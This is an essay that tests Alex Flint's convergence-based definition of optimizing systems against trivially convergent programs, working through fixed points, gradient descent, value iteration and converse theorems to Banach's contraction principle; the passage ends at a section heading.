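# Do trivially convergent algorithms show that convergence-based definitions of optimization are too broad?

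## The definition and the objection to it

In computer science, an optimization problem has a feasible region, which is the set of allowed candidates, and an objective function, which gives each candidate a score. An optimization algorithm outputs the candidate with the best score, or one close to it. Engineers use the word "optimization" more loosely, for improving a factory or a machine until it serves its purpose. Researchers in the theory of agency, the study of what it takes for something to act towards goals, want a wider account than either. They ask what a physical process must be like to count as optimization, whether it happens in a computer, in a forest or on a building site.

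According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, people tend to feel that they know an optimizing system when they see one, but the field has no agreed formal definition. Under convergence-based definitions, one family of proposals, a system optimizes if it reliably reaches a small set of states from a larger set, despite disturbance. An observer can apply such a definition without knowing what anyone intends. But some trivial programs appear to meet it. A program that just repeatedly sets a variable to zero reaches one state from a great many and returns to it after a disturbance, yet few people would say that it is optimizing anything.

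### States, rules and attractors

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change under a fixed rule. A state describes the system at one moment; for a program with a single variable, it can be just the variable's value. The configuration space is the set of all states that one treats as possible for the system. An update rule turns the present state into the next one, and applying it repeatedly traces a path, or orbit, through the configuration space.

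John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (revised 2001) give the example of a rule that replaces x, a number between 0 and 1, with x²(3 − 2x). From 0.4 the rule leads to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and so on towards 0. From 0.6 it leads to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and so on towards 1. The numbers 0, 1/2 and 1 are fixed points, which are states that the rule leaves unchanged. The points 0 and 1 are attractors because the state returns to them after a small change, such as from 0 to 0.01. The point 1/2 is not an attractor, because a state moved from there to 0.51 goes on to 1. The basin of attraction of 0 is the set of starting states that lead to it, which here is every number below 1/2. The numbers above 1/2 form the basin of 1.

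For a set of states to be attracting in Milnor's sense, the rule must map the set onto itself, states that start close enough to it must stay close, and every state in some surrounding region must end up there. None of these conditions follows from the others. Milnor describes a rule on a circle under which every point eventually arrives at one spot, but points just beyond the spot travel almost a full lap first, so the spot is not stable. A rule can also have more than one attracting set. For real x, the interval from 0 to 1 is attracting under the rule x²(3 − 2x), and so is each endpoint, so the mathematics alone does not determine which set to call the target.

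Milnor adds in a footnote that evolutionary biologists at one of his talks objected to the word "attractor" because to them it implied a purposive mechanism steering evolution. He explains that the word describes where typical orbits go and doesn't imply any agency pulling them there. Convergence-based definitions apply the word "optimizing", which many people hear as purposive, to this same mathematics.

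### Flint's definition

Most of the later argument is about the version of the definition that Alex Flint gave in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency, with the same targets, despite perturbations. A perturbation is a change made to the system's state from outside while it is running.

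The "system" is physically closed and includes both what does the optimizing and what is optimized. For a program, this means the computer as well as the variable, and the configurations are strictly arrangements of the computer's atoms. The target set may have one member, such as the right answer to a sum, or very many, such as all the shapes a full-grown tree might have, but it must be small relative to the basin. Flint uses this requirement to exclude an example from Daniel Filan, who had pointed out that some definitions absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a small region. With the cap on, water inside the bottle stays inside, but water outside never goes in, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

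A push that leaves the state inside the basin only gives the system a new starting point, so for such pushes the clause about perturbations adds nothing to the one before it. The clause is useful because it raises the question of which pushes the system can absorb. Flint does not require robustness in every direction, only in some. On his account, moving billiard balls have none, because if someone moves one of them before they come to rest, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite given a small push enters a new orbit and does not return to the old one.

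His opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves an estimate a little way downhill on an objective function. The objective is (x² − 2)², which is zero exactly when x² is 2. The program starts with x at 1.0, computes the slope 4x(x² − 2), subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x, and repeats until the slope is almost nil. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004 and continues upwards. Now suppose that someone stops the program with a debugger and overwrites x with 3. The slope there is 84, the estimate drops to 2.916, and the program heads back to the answer it would have reached anyway. Most programs would crash after such treatment, or output something wrong. (Flint takes the basin to be every number that the variable can hold, which is too generous. A start at −1 leads to minus the square root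 of two, and at exactly 0 the slope vanishes and the program stops. Over a fair range of positive numbers the claim is correct.)

The same description fits a crew of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder takes down a wall, the crew rebuilds it. It also fits a tree, which keeps growing towards full size after it loses a branch, and may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base. Flint wanted one concept to cover the program, the crew and the tree without assuming that each contains an optimizer, a distinct part that acts on the rest. An earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky started from an agent's preferences and measured how improbable it was that the world would satisfy them so well by chance. Flint starts from the whole system because a tree contains no such agent. Its DNA sits in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery,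 and natural selection explains how trees came to exist but does not drive the growth of this one. He concludes that "is X an optimizer?" sometimes has no answer, and that one should ask instead whether the system as a whole is an optimizing system.

Flint grades such systems on robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many dimensions the system can absorb perturbations along, and how large those perturbations can be. Duality is how clearly one can distinguish an engine of optimization from an object of optimization. Retargetability is how easily a very small change can give the system a different target set while keeping it equally robust.

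A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so it is an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier across the slope is enough to stop it. If a robot is added with the task of getting the ball to the bottom, the combined system can also get past the barrier, because the robot lifts the ball over. Adding the robot also makes it easy to distinguish the engine of optimization, the robot, from its object, the ball. A flipped sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point, whereas no microscopic change would do that to a ball on its own. The robot also adds new ways to fail, such as a cut wire. Flint infers that systems range continuously from weak to strong optimization, with no sharp line between those that optimize and those that do not.

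### The program that sets a variable to zero

In July 2020 the AI researcher Adam Gleave commented on the essay. He called the definition his favourite formalisation of optimization so far, then gave the example of a computer program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. He objected that a larger variable makes the program look like a more powerful optimizer, even though its task is no harder. The example also raises a more basic objection, that the definition is too broad if it counts such a program as an optimizer at all.

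The following three programs closely resemble Gleave's. Each line is the entire body of an infinite loop.

```
reset:     x = 0
clamp:     x = min(max(x, 0), 10)
halving:   x = x / 2
```

If x starts at 37, the reset changes it to 0 on the first pass, as it would any other number. The clamp, which moves a value outside an interval to the nearest end and leaves values inside unchanged, changes it to 10. The halving rule takes it to 18.5, 9.25, 4.625 and so on towards 0. If someone then uses a debugger to change x to a million, the reset returns it to 0 and the clamp returns it to 10 on the next pass, while the halving rule brings it back towards 0 gradually. This is the same behaviour that made the square-root program look remarkable.

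Yet these look like trivially convergent algorithms, which converge robustly but seem to involve no search or pursuit of a goal. Physical systems can behave the same way. Another reader of the essay asked about a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any initial distribution of heat.

A definition that excludes the three rules must still classify other systems plausibly, including gradient descent for the square root of two and Flint's robot with its ball. A thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is below the set temperature and off when it is above, falls somewhere between these and the reset. It is a useful test because people disagree about whether it pursues anything.

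### When a counterexample counts

A silly-sounding example like the reset refutes the definition only if three conditions hold. First, the reset must satisfy the definition when the system includes the hardware, as it does for Flint. Second, the judgement that a reset does not optimize must be sound. Third, the definition must have been meant to respect judgements of that kind, which depends on what sort of definition it is.

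The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several sorts of definition. A stipulative definition assigns a term a meaning regardless of earlier use, so a clash with earlier use is no objection. A descriptive definition is meant to fit a term's existing use. If it is also meant to hold in every possible case, then a single merely possible case where it conflicts with usage counts against it. An explication, a notion due to Rudolf Carnap, is meant to fit the central uses of a term but may depart from the others. For instance, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition makes two ordered pairs equal exactly when their components match, which is what mathematicians need. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary notion, but this mismatch does not matter.

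Flint's definition is closest to an explication. He overrules ordinary usage where it conflicts with his definition. When he answers the objection that a tree has no intention of reaching full size, he says that we project the expectation of a central mind from ourselves. But he also says that convergent systems are the ones we should "rightly" call optimizing systems, and he counts it as a merit that his definition excludes the bottle cap. By the same standard, admitting a reset may count against it. However, he had already knowingly admitted the rolling ball, and when a commenter asked about a black hole at the centre of a galaxy, he admitted that too, conceding that his was not yet a good definition of agency. So an objector has to identify a problem with the reset that does not apply equally to the ball.

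Weatherson (2003) argues in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that philosophers often trust judgements like the one about the reset too far. His example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most epistemologists abandoned it because of Gettier cases, in which someone has good grounds for a belief that is true only by luck and, intuitively, does not know. Weatherson holds that a counterexample counts against a theory but does not by itself refute it. It also matters whether the theory has unacceptable consequences elsewhere, whether it picks out something of theoretical importance, and whether it is simple. A counterexample counts for less when the intuition is weak or the case is far-fetched, and for less still if we can explain why people have the intuition even though it is mistaken. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary.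 Paul Grice replied that it is voluntary, but that saying so sounds odd because we seldom call an action voluntary unless something about it is suspect.

A defender of convergence-based definitions could use Grice's idea that a true statement can sound wrong when there is no reason to make it. Perhaps the reset does optimize, and saying so sounds wrong only because nobody doubted where the variable would end up. This argument has some force, but I would not rely on it alone.

 

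Programs reset variables all the time, so the case is not far-fetched, and the intuition about it is strong. Weatherson's other tests give mixed results. The definition is simple, which counts in its favor. Its theoretical importance is harder to judge. Flint himself says that an optimizing system is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with one or more attractors, and a second term would add little unless it captured something the existing one misses.

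Three conclusions are possible. The trivial cases may refute the definition outright, in which case a definition should start from something other than convergence, such as the computation inside a system. They may show only that the definition lacks a condition, so that an optimizing system must converge and also do something else, such as carry out an internal search. Or they may be optimization after all, of a low degree or an uninteresting kind. *Defining optimization* tends to "bite this bullet" and take the third view of simple attractors, counting them as optimizers and looking for the more interesting class of optimizers among agents.

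Each of the three responses faces a difficulty. Abandoning convergence requires another account of what the square-root program, the tree and the builders have in common. An extra condition has to exclude the halving rule while keeping gradient descent, although both work by shrinking an error a little at a time. Accepting the cases as weak optimization requires a measure that rates the reset as weak, and Gleave's remark about large variables suggests that the obvious measure will not.

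## Checking whether resets and clamps meet the definition

The table below applies each clause of Flint's definition to the test cases. For simplicity, it treats only the values of one variable as the states of each program, whereas Flint includes the whole computer in the state.

| Case | Configuration space | Basin of attraction | Target set | Recovery from perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, executed once | Values of x | All of them | 0 | None once the line has run |
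| Reset, in a loop | Values of x | All of them | 0 | Complete, on the next pass |
| Clamp, in a loop | Values of x | Every finite number | The interval from 0 to 10 | Back into the interval on the next pass, but a value moved within the interval stays where it is |
| Halving rule, in a loop | Values of x | Every finite number | 0 | Gradual |
| Gradient descent for the square root of two | Values of the estimate | Positive numbers up to about 15.87, and some beyond | Numbers very close to the root | Gradual while the loop runs, none after it exits |
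| Thermostat | Room temperature, heater on or off | Temperatures from which the heater, or heat loss to the outside, can bring the room back | A narrow band around the set temperature | Gradual, if the heater is strong enough |
| Robot and ball | Positions of ball, robot and obstacles | Ball anywhere in the valley, robot working | Ball at the bottom | From moved balls and from barriers, but not from serious damage to the robot |

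### Running the reset once or in a loop

The line `x = 0` sets x to 0 whatever its earlier value, so it takes a large set of states to a single state even if it runs only once. But if someone changes x to 5 afterwards, it stays at 5, because the line doesn't run again. A single assignment therefore has a basin and a target set but cannot recover from a later disturbance. Inside an endless loop, the same line corrects every change on the next pass.

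newstorkcity, a user of the forum LessWrong, compared a program with a fixed output to an iterative program working on a single register, a small storage location in a processor. For both programs, the basin is anything the register can hold and the target is one particular number. Looping the fixed-output program gives it the same time horizon as the iterative one. newstorkcity saw nothing in the definition that would make the iterative program more of an optimizer, and thought that the fixed output might even come out ahead because it arrives sooner.

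The halving rule also passes, although in exact arithmetic it never arrives. Starting from 37, x gets as close to 0 as one likes but stays positive. Flint requires only a tendency to evolve towards the target, and his square-root program also stops just short of its answer. On a real computer the halving rule does arrive: with standard 64-bit numbers, 37 becomes exactly 0 after 1,080 passes, when the result is too small to store. (The rule is a contraction mapping, a rule that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, and a theorem guarantees that such rules converge.)

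### The clamp's target set

The clamp's target set has to be the whole interval from 0 to 10. The clamp takes every starting value above 10 to 10 and every starting value below 0 to 0, but the two endpoints alone fail the perturbation clause, because if x is 10 and someone changes it to 7, the clamp leaves it at 7.

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* allows a perturbation to change which member of the target set the system reaches. A tree that loses a branch grows into a differently shaped full-grown tree, and he still counts it as an optimizing system. The clamp meets the definition for the same reason, even though a value moved from 3 to 7 does not return to 3.

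Allowing the target to be a set with many different members weakens Flint's reason for excluding the billiard balls, which is that they stop in a different arrangement after a disturbance. "All the balls at rest" is also a set of configurations, and a small one if configurations include velocities. The balls reach it from any start, and they reach it again after someone knocks one of them, so the billiard table seems to qualify along with the tree and the clamp. Requiring the system to return to the same member would exclude the tree too. So someone who wants to exclude the clamp because it does nothing inside its interval would need a further reason to keep the tree.

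The clamp could fail the clause about size, since Flint does not specify how small a target set must be. If x is a 32-bit integer, the interval contains 11 of about 4.3 billion possible values. If x can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 15, the interval contains 11 of 16, which is hard to call small. (The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size gives the bits of optimization.) The reset avoids this problem because its target set is a single value.

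### The square-root program from different starts

Flint writes that the initial estimate in his square-root program, which has a step size of 0.001, "can be any number whatsoever". The figures below are not in his essay but come from working through his code. Each pass of the loop replaces x with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

| Start | Next values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, 1.012 | The square root of two, after about 1,300 passes |
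| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, 4.70 | The square root of two |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, −4.74 | Minus the square root of two |
| 30 | −77.76, 1,802, about −23.4 million | Diverges |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, −1.012 | Minus the square root of two |
| 0 | none | Halts at once, with 0 as its answer |

The factor in brackets, 1.008 − 0.004x², explains these results. When x is between about −15.87 and 15.87, the factor is positive, so the estimate keeps its sign and settles on the root with that sign. Outside that range, the factor is negative and the estimate changes sign. If the estimate is below about 22.4 in absolute value, it also gets closer to zero, so it still reaches one of the roots, but a small change in the starting value can change which one. From 20, the program ends at the negative root. From 21, it goes to −15.876, then to 0.003, and then rises slowly to the positive root.

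When the estimate is above about 22.4, the factor is below −1, so each pass flips the estimate's sign and increases its magnitude. Starting from 30, the estimate exceeds 10¹⁶⁷ after six passes, and on the seventh Python stops with an overflow error. Overwriting the estimate with 3 while the program runs is therefore harmless, but overwriting it with 20 gives the wrong root, and overwriting it with 30 crashes the program.

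Starts very near 0 also fail. The loop exits when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, which is already true of any start within about 1.25 billionths of 0. This range is narrow but contains many of the possible starts, because Flint describes the starting set as every floating-point number that the computer can represent, and those numbers are densest near 0. Of all the finite values that a Python floating-point variable can hold, about 48.5% make the program halt at once near 0 and about 49.8% make it diverge. Only about 1.7% lead to either root, and half of those lead to the negative one, so a start picked at random from these values would reach the square root of two less than 1% of the time.

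A sensible user would start from a number like 1 instead. The program still meets the definition if we take its basin to be a modest range of positive numbers, say from 0.001 to 15. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a finite extent, and his only mistake is about how wide this one is. The reset's basin, however, includes every number. In Python, the reset even recovers if someone replaces the number with a word, which would crash the clamp, the halving rule and the square-root program.

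In his more general example of gradient descent, Flint assumes that the objective function is globally convex (roughly, that it curves upwards everywhere) and says the algorithm will then certainly reach the optimum given enough time. The square-root program's objective, (x² − 2)², is not convex, because it has a hump at 0. Even convexity would not guarantee convergence, since gradient descent with a step of 0.001 diverges on the convex function x⁴ from any start beyond about 22.36 in absolute value.

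The square-root program also stops correcting its variable once the slope is small enough for the loop to exit. If someone then changes the estimate to 3, it stays at 3. In this respect the finished program resembles a reset executed once. Without the exit test, it would keep correcting the estimate indefinitely, so its difference from the looped reset is superficial. But as Flint wrote it, his own example has a narrower basin than the looped reset and recovers from changes for a shorter time.

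### Whether one step counts as evolving

A defender of the definition might argue that the reset doesn't qualify, because Flint requires a tendency to "evolve" towards the target and the reset jumps to 0 in a single pass, which arguably isn't evolving. This reading would also exclude the clamp, but not the square-root program, which takes 1,300 passes.

But requiring a minimum number of steps would also leave in the halving rule, which seems no less trivial than the reset, and a program that moves x one unit closer to 0 on each pass. The requirement would therefore exclude only the trivial algorithms that converge quickly.

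It would also exclude some gradient descent. On the objective x², whose slope is 2x, gradient descent with step size s replaces x with x − 2sx. A step size of 1/4 gives x/2, which is the halving rule, and a step size of 1/2 gives 0, which is the reset. The clamp is gradient descent with a step size of 1/2 on the squared distance between x and the interval. The reset and the halving rule therefore differ only in step size, and the reset's step size is the best possible. It would be odd if tuning an optimization algorithm to reach the answer immediately meant that it no longer optimized.

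Even the square-root program can reach the root in one step, from a starting value close to 15.12. If evolving required intermediate states, the program would evolve when started from 10 but not from that value.

The number of steps also depends on the level of description. One pass of the reset is a single step for the programmer, but the processor takes many smaller physical steps to fetch the instruction and change the voltages in a memory cell. Flint insists on describing systems physically, so he can't easily rely on the programmer's count.

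### Counting the whole computer

That insistence might seem to exclude the reset. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says it is "of utmost importance" to analyse a physical system, and he warns against treating the configuration space of gradient descent as just the numbers on which the objective is defined. He wants to study complete systems rather than an inert part that something outside it is optimizing. For gradient descent, the basin contains the arrangements of atoms in which a working computer is running the algorithm, and the target set contains those in which the right memory cells hold the optimum.

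A variable on its own is an inert part in this sense, since x does not set itself to 0. The estimate in the square-root program is inert too, and in both cases the remedy is to include the hardware in the system. The reset's basin then contains the arrangements in which a working computer is running the loop, whatever the memory cells for x hold, and its target set contains those in which these cells hold 0. If x occupies 64 bits, the cells have 2⁶⁴ possible contents for each setting of the rest of the machine, and the loop takes all of them to 0. Cutting the power or corrupting the code destroys this tendency, as it does in the square-root program. So the reset satisfies the definition when the hardware is included, which was the first condition for it to count as a counterexample.

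The physical requirement limits how large an objector can make the basin. On paper, an objector can make it as large as they like by adding dummy variables to a model and declaring that the program sets them all to zero. In a physical computer, each extra variable needs memory. This only partly answers Gleave's complaint about larger variables, because memory is cheap and a program that clears a gigabyte of it is easy to write.

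Taken literally, the requirement would exclude far too much. Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics implies that a set of exact states (the position and momentum of every particle) keeps the same volume as a closed system evolves. So if every state in the basin ends up in the target set, the target set must be at least as large as the basin. When a computer overwrites a variable, for example, the difference between the old values is preserved in tiny differences in the motion of the surrounding atoms, mostly as heat. On this reading no closed system meets the definition, including the reset, the square-root program and the crew of builders.

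To avoid this, one has to consider only a few physical features, such as the contents of certain memory cells or the position of a ball. Flint does this in practice when he defines the target set by what the memory cells hold. If he allows it for the square-root program, he has no reason to forbid it for the reset.

### The perturbation clause

The remaining possibility is that the reset fails the clause about perturbations. A review posted below *The ground of optimization* calls this clause redundant. That is true for a single push within the basin, which only gives the system a new starting point. Every value of x lies in the looped reset's basin, so a single push to x cannot make the reset fail the clause.

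Flint says that his square-root program is robust only to changes in the current estimate. A stricter version of the clause might require a program to recover from changes to any of its variables. The square-root program fails this test because it also stores the step size. Setting the step size to 0 stops the estimate from moving, and making it negative moves the estimate away from the root. The reset passes because it has only one variable and recovers from any change to it. Neither program recovers from arbitrary changes to its code.

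The clause would also add something if it covered repeated pushes. The argument for redundancy assumes that the system has time to recover, which it may not have if it is disturbed on every pass. Suppose someone adds 1 to x after each pass. The reset still returns x to 0 every time. Once x has drifted up to 10, the clamp keeps returning it from 11 to 10. Under the halving rule, x no longer approaches 0 but settles into a cycle between 1 and 2.

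The square-root program does worse than any of them. From its usual start at 1, the estimate drifts upwards until it alternates between about 5.4 and 6.4, and it never returns to 1.41, because each pass corrects only a small part of the error. A larger step would help near the root but would make the program diverge from starts closer to 0. If the clause required recovery from these repeated pushes, it would exclude Flint's own example and still include the reset.

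## Contraction mappings that solve real problems

The looped reset meets the definition, so a critic who wants to exclude it has to find something that trivial programs have and real optimization methods lack. The reset and the halving rule are contraction mappings, and the theorem that guarantees their convergence also covers standard methods for fitting models and for planning. A critic who excluded the trivial programs because their convergence is automatic would therefore have to exclude those methods too.

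### Banach's theorem

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of states. A rule f is a contraction mapping with factor c, where c is below 1, if

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all states x and y. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that such a rule has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads there from any start. The space has to be complete, which means roughly that it has no points missing. On the positive numbers alone, for instance, the halving rule has no fixed point, because 0 is not among them. Meyers (1965), in *Some Extensions of Banach's Contraction Theorem*, called the theorem the most fruitful means of proving that iterative processes converge.

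The proof is short. Suppose that the first application of the rule moves the state a distance s. The next application moves it at most cs, the one after that at most c²s, and so on. After n applications, all the moves still to come add up to at most

cⁿs + cⁿ⁺¹s + cⁿ⁺²s + … = cⁿs / (1 − c).

This total shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the states get arbitrarily close to one another, and because the space is complete, they converge to a limit. A contraction mapping is continuous, so the rule leaves this limit unchanged. There cannot be a second fixed point, because the rule would keep the two the same distance apart, and a contraction mapping must bring them closer.

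The quantity cⁿs / (1 − c) is also an upper bound on the distance between the nth state and the answer. You can calculate it from c and the size of the first move, s, without knowing the answer. For the halving rule started at 37, s is 18.5 and c is 1/2, so after ten passes the bound is 37/1,024, or about 0.036, and the actual distance equals the bound.

Contraction mappings also withstand repeated pushes. If someone moves the state by up to δ after every pass, the distance to the fixed point settles at no more than δ / (1 − c). For the halving rule and pushes of 1, this bound is 2, the highest value in its cycle. A contraction mapping therefore meets every requirement of Flint's definition, with the whole space as its basin of attraction and a single state as its target.

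The reset is a contraction mapping with factor 0, because it sends any two numbers to the same place. The halving rule has factor 1/2. The clamp is not a contraction mapping, because it leaves 3 and 7 where they are. It is only nonexpansive, meaning it never increases a distance, which is why Soleymani and Farina (2026) use a many-dimensional clamp inside a much more elaborate algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Being nonexpansive does not guarantee convergence. For example, the rule that replaces x with −x preserves every distance but alternates forever.

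A typical thermostat is not a contraction mapping either, because the room keeps warming and cooling within a narrow band instead of settling at one state. The square-root program contracts near its answer, with a factor of about 0.984, but moves estimates farther apart near 0. So the proposed mark of triviality doesn't apply to the clamp, one of the three programs it was supposed to identify.

### Gradient descent as a contraction mapping

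Gradient descent with step size η replaces an estimate x with x − ηg′(x), where g is the objective function and g′ is its slope. Suppose the second derivative g″ always lies between two positive numbers μ and L. The lower bound μ makes g strongly convex, and the upper bound L makes it smooth.

Take two estimates, x and y. By the mean value theorem, some point z between them satisfies g′(x) − g′(y) = g″(z)(x − y). After one step, the difference between the estimates is therefore

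(x − y) − η(g′(x) − g′(y)) = (1 − ηg″(z))(x − y).

Since g″(z) lies between μ and L, the factor in front of (x − y) lies between 1 − ηL and 1 − ημ. Its absolute value is at most

max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|),

which is below 1 whenever η is positive and smaller than 2/L. Under that condition, gradient descent is a contraction mapping.

With several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along its main directions. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) repeats the derivation using the Hessian at a single point between the two estimates. Such a point may not exist, but the average Hessian along the line between the estimates works, and its eigenvalues stay within the same bounds. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) avoids second derivatives and gets the weaker factor √(1 − ημ) for steps below 1/L. This factor is still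 less than 1, so Banach's theorem again shows that the method reaches the global minimum.

Many practical problems satisfy these conditions. Ridge regression, for example, fits a linear formula to data by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. Nobody doubts that gradient descent on this objective is optimization, yet with a small enough step it is a contraction mapping. This is because the penalty adds a fixed positive amount to the curvature in every direction, which makes the objective strongly convex.

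The size of the contraction factor does not separate useful methods from trivial ones. If the curvatures range from 1 to 100, the best step size for gradient descent is 2/101 and the factor is 99/101, so it can need 346 steps to cut its error to a thousandth of its starting value, far more than the halving rule needs. But a loop that multiplies x by 99/101 has the same factor and is as trivial as halving.

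A contraction factor of 0 doesn't distinguish trivial algorithms from useful ones either. Newton's method uses the curvature as well as the slope to choose its step. On a quadratic objective in many variables with positive curvature in every direction, it reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point, so its factor is 0, like the reset's. It in effect overwrites x with a constant, but it has to solve a system of linear equations to find that constant.

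The clamp behaves differently because its objective, the squared distance from the interval, is flat inside the interval, so μ is 0 and the formula gives a factor of 1. By this standard, both algorithms resemble gradient descent, the clamp on a convex objective with many minima and the reset on an objective with one.

### Value iteration as a contraction mapping

Value iteration is a standard method for planning a sequence of actions when each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. The value of a state is the largest total of discounted rewards obtainable from it. Value iteration starts from any guess at the values and improves it in sweeps. For each state, a sweep scores every available action by adding the immediate reward to 0.9 times the current value of the next state, then gives the state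 the score of its best action.

Consider a problem with two states. In A, one may stay for a reward of 0 or move to B for a reward of −1. In B, one stays and receives 1 per step. A sweep replaces the old values with

V(A) = max(0.9 V(A), −1 + 0.9 V(B))

V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B),

where the values on the right are those from the previous sweep. Starting from zero, the sweeps give these results:

| Sweep | Score for staying in A | Score for moving to B | New V(A) | New V(B) |
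|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 1.439 | 1.439 | 3.439 |
| 50 | 7.15 | 7.95 | 7.95 | 9.95 |

For the first two sweeps, staying in A looks better. By the third, the value of B has grown enough to outweigh the penalty for moving, so moving looks better. The values converge to 8 for A and 10 for B, which satisfy both equations, since 10 is 1 + 9 and 8 is the larger of 7.2 and −1 + 9.

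A sweep is a contraction mapping when the distance between two sets of values is measured by the largest difference in any one state, known as the max norm. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, the scores they give to any action differ by at most 0.9D, because the rewards are the same and the discount multiplies the rest by 0.9. Taking the larger of two scores cannot widen this gap, since the maximum of several numbers changes by no more than the number that changes most, so after the sweep the guesses differ by at most 0.9D. The same argument works for any number of states and actions, and for any discount below 1. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2024) cites Eric Denardo's observation that contraction mappings underlie many of the classical models of dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value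 iteration.

Banach's theorem then guarantees convergence to 8 and 10 from any start, but the choice in A can take much longer to become correct. From an initial guess of 100 for A and −50 for B, moving becomes the better choice only at the 29th sweep. Lee (2026), in *Beyond The Bellman Fixed Point*, remarks that the usual contraction argument gives only a coarse account of when the choices become optimal. He studies a version of value iteration that stores a value for each action, and finds that the choices can be right while the values are still wrong, provided the errors are nearly equal. In the two-state problem, moving is better whenever V(B) exceeds V(A) by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so adding a million to both values would not change the choice. Starting from zero, the gap is 1 after the first sweep and 1.9 after the second, so moving becomes the better choice at the third.

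Value iteration contracts at the same rate as a loop that multiplies x by 0.9, but its programmer may not know the result in advance. If the penalty for moving were 10 instead of 1, value iteration would converge to a value of 0 for state A, and the best action there would be to stay. Whether taking a maximum counts as search is a separate question, but a definition of optimization that excluded value iteration would be hard to defend.

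### The converse theorems

Whether a rule contracts depends on how one measures distance, and a series of converse theorems shows that a suitable metric is nearly always available. This matters because a critic might object that these examples are special and that the serious methods converge without contracting. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) does point out that several widely used methods fail to contract in the natural metric, or contract only near a fixed point, but such methods may still contract in another metric.

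Bessaga (1959) proved the earliest of these results in *On the converse of Banach "fixed-point principle"*. Suppose a rule has a unique fixed point, and still has only one when applied twice, three times or any other number of times. Then, for every c between 0 and 1, some complete metric makes the rule a contraction mapping with factor c. The condition on repeated application excludes cycles. For example, replacing x with −x has the unique fixed point 0, but doing it twice leaves every number unchanged.

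Bessaga's condition is so weak that some rules that diverge in the ordinary sense satisfy it. Doubling x is one such rule, because its only fixed point is 0 however many times one applies it. If we define the distance between two nonzero numbers x and y as |1/x − 1/y|, and the distance from x to 0 as |1/x|, then doubling both numbers halves the distance between them, so doubling is a contraction mapping with factor 1/2. The metric is complete, but under it a million is closer to 0 than 1 is. We therefore learn very little about a process from knowing only that it contracts in some metric.

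In 1967, Philip Meyers proved a stronger converse, in which the new metric must be topologically equivalent to the old one, so that the same sequences converge to the same limits. This rules out the metric in the doubling example. As Daskalakis and colleagues state the theorem, the space must be compact, the rule must be continuous, and every start must lead to the unique fixed point. On the number line, an interval with its endpoints is compact, but the whole line is not. There must also be a region around the fixed point where all states get and stay within any given distance of it after the same number of steps.

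Leader (1977), in *A Topological Characterization of Banach Contractions*, removed the need for compactness by proving that a continuous rule is a contraction mapping in some topologically equivalent metric if and only if every orbit converges to the same point and the convergence is uniform on some region around that point. Milnor's rule on the circle fails the second requirement because its fixed point attracts every orbit but is not stable, so no equivalent metric makes the rule contract. The requirement is easy to overlook, and *Even continuity and the Banach contraction principle* (1978) gives a counterexample to one of Meyers's corollaries and adds a condition on the iterates that repairs it. Hitzler and Seda (2001), in *A "Converse" of the Banach Contraction Mapping Theorem*, did not require the metric to be equivalent. They constructed a complete metric with factor 1/2 for any rule,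 including Milnor's, that converges from every start to a unique fixed point in a space that meets a very mild condition.

Daskalakis and colleagues wanted a metric that an analyst could also use to work out how many steps the process will take to get close to its target in the original metric. They proved that one exists under conditions close to Leader's, and illustrated it with power iteration, a common method for finding the principal eigenvector of a matrix (the direction that the matrix stretches most). The method multiplies a vector by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Power iteration does not contract in the ordinary metric. In their example, the matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and one step takes two vectors from about 0.14 apart to about 0.20 apart.

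Power iteration does contract in the metric they construct instead. For this matrix, their metric amounts to comparing vectors by the ratio of the second coordinate to the first. The two vectors in the example have ratios 2 and 3, and one step turns these into 1 and 1.5. Each step halves the ratio, so power iteration on this matrix is the halving rule in different coordinates. To call power iteration an optimization method and the halving rule a trivial program, the critic would have to classify the same process differently depending on whether it is written in vectors or ratios.

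### Quantities that always go down

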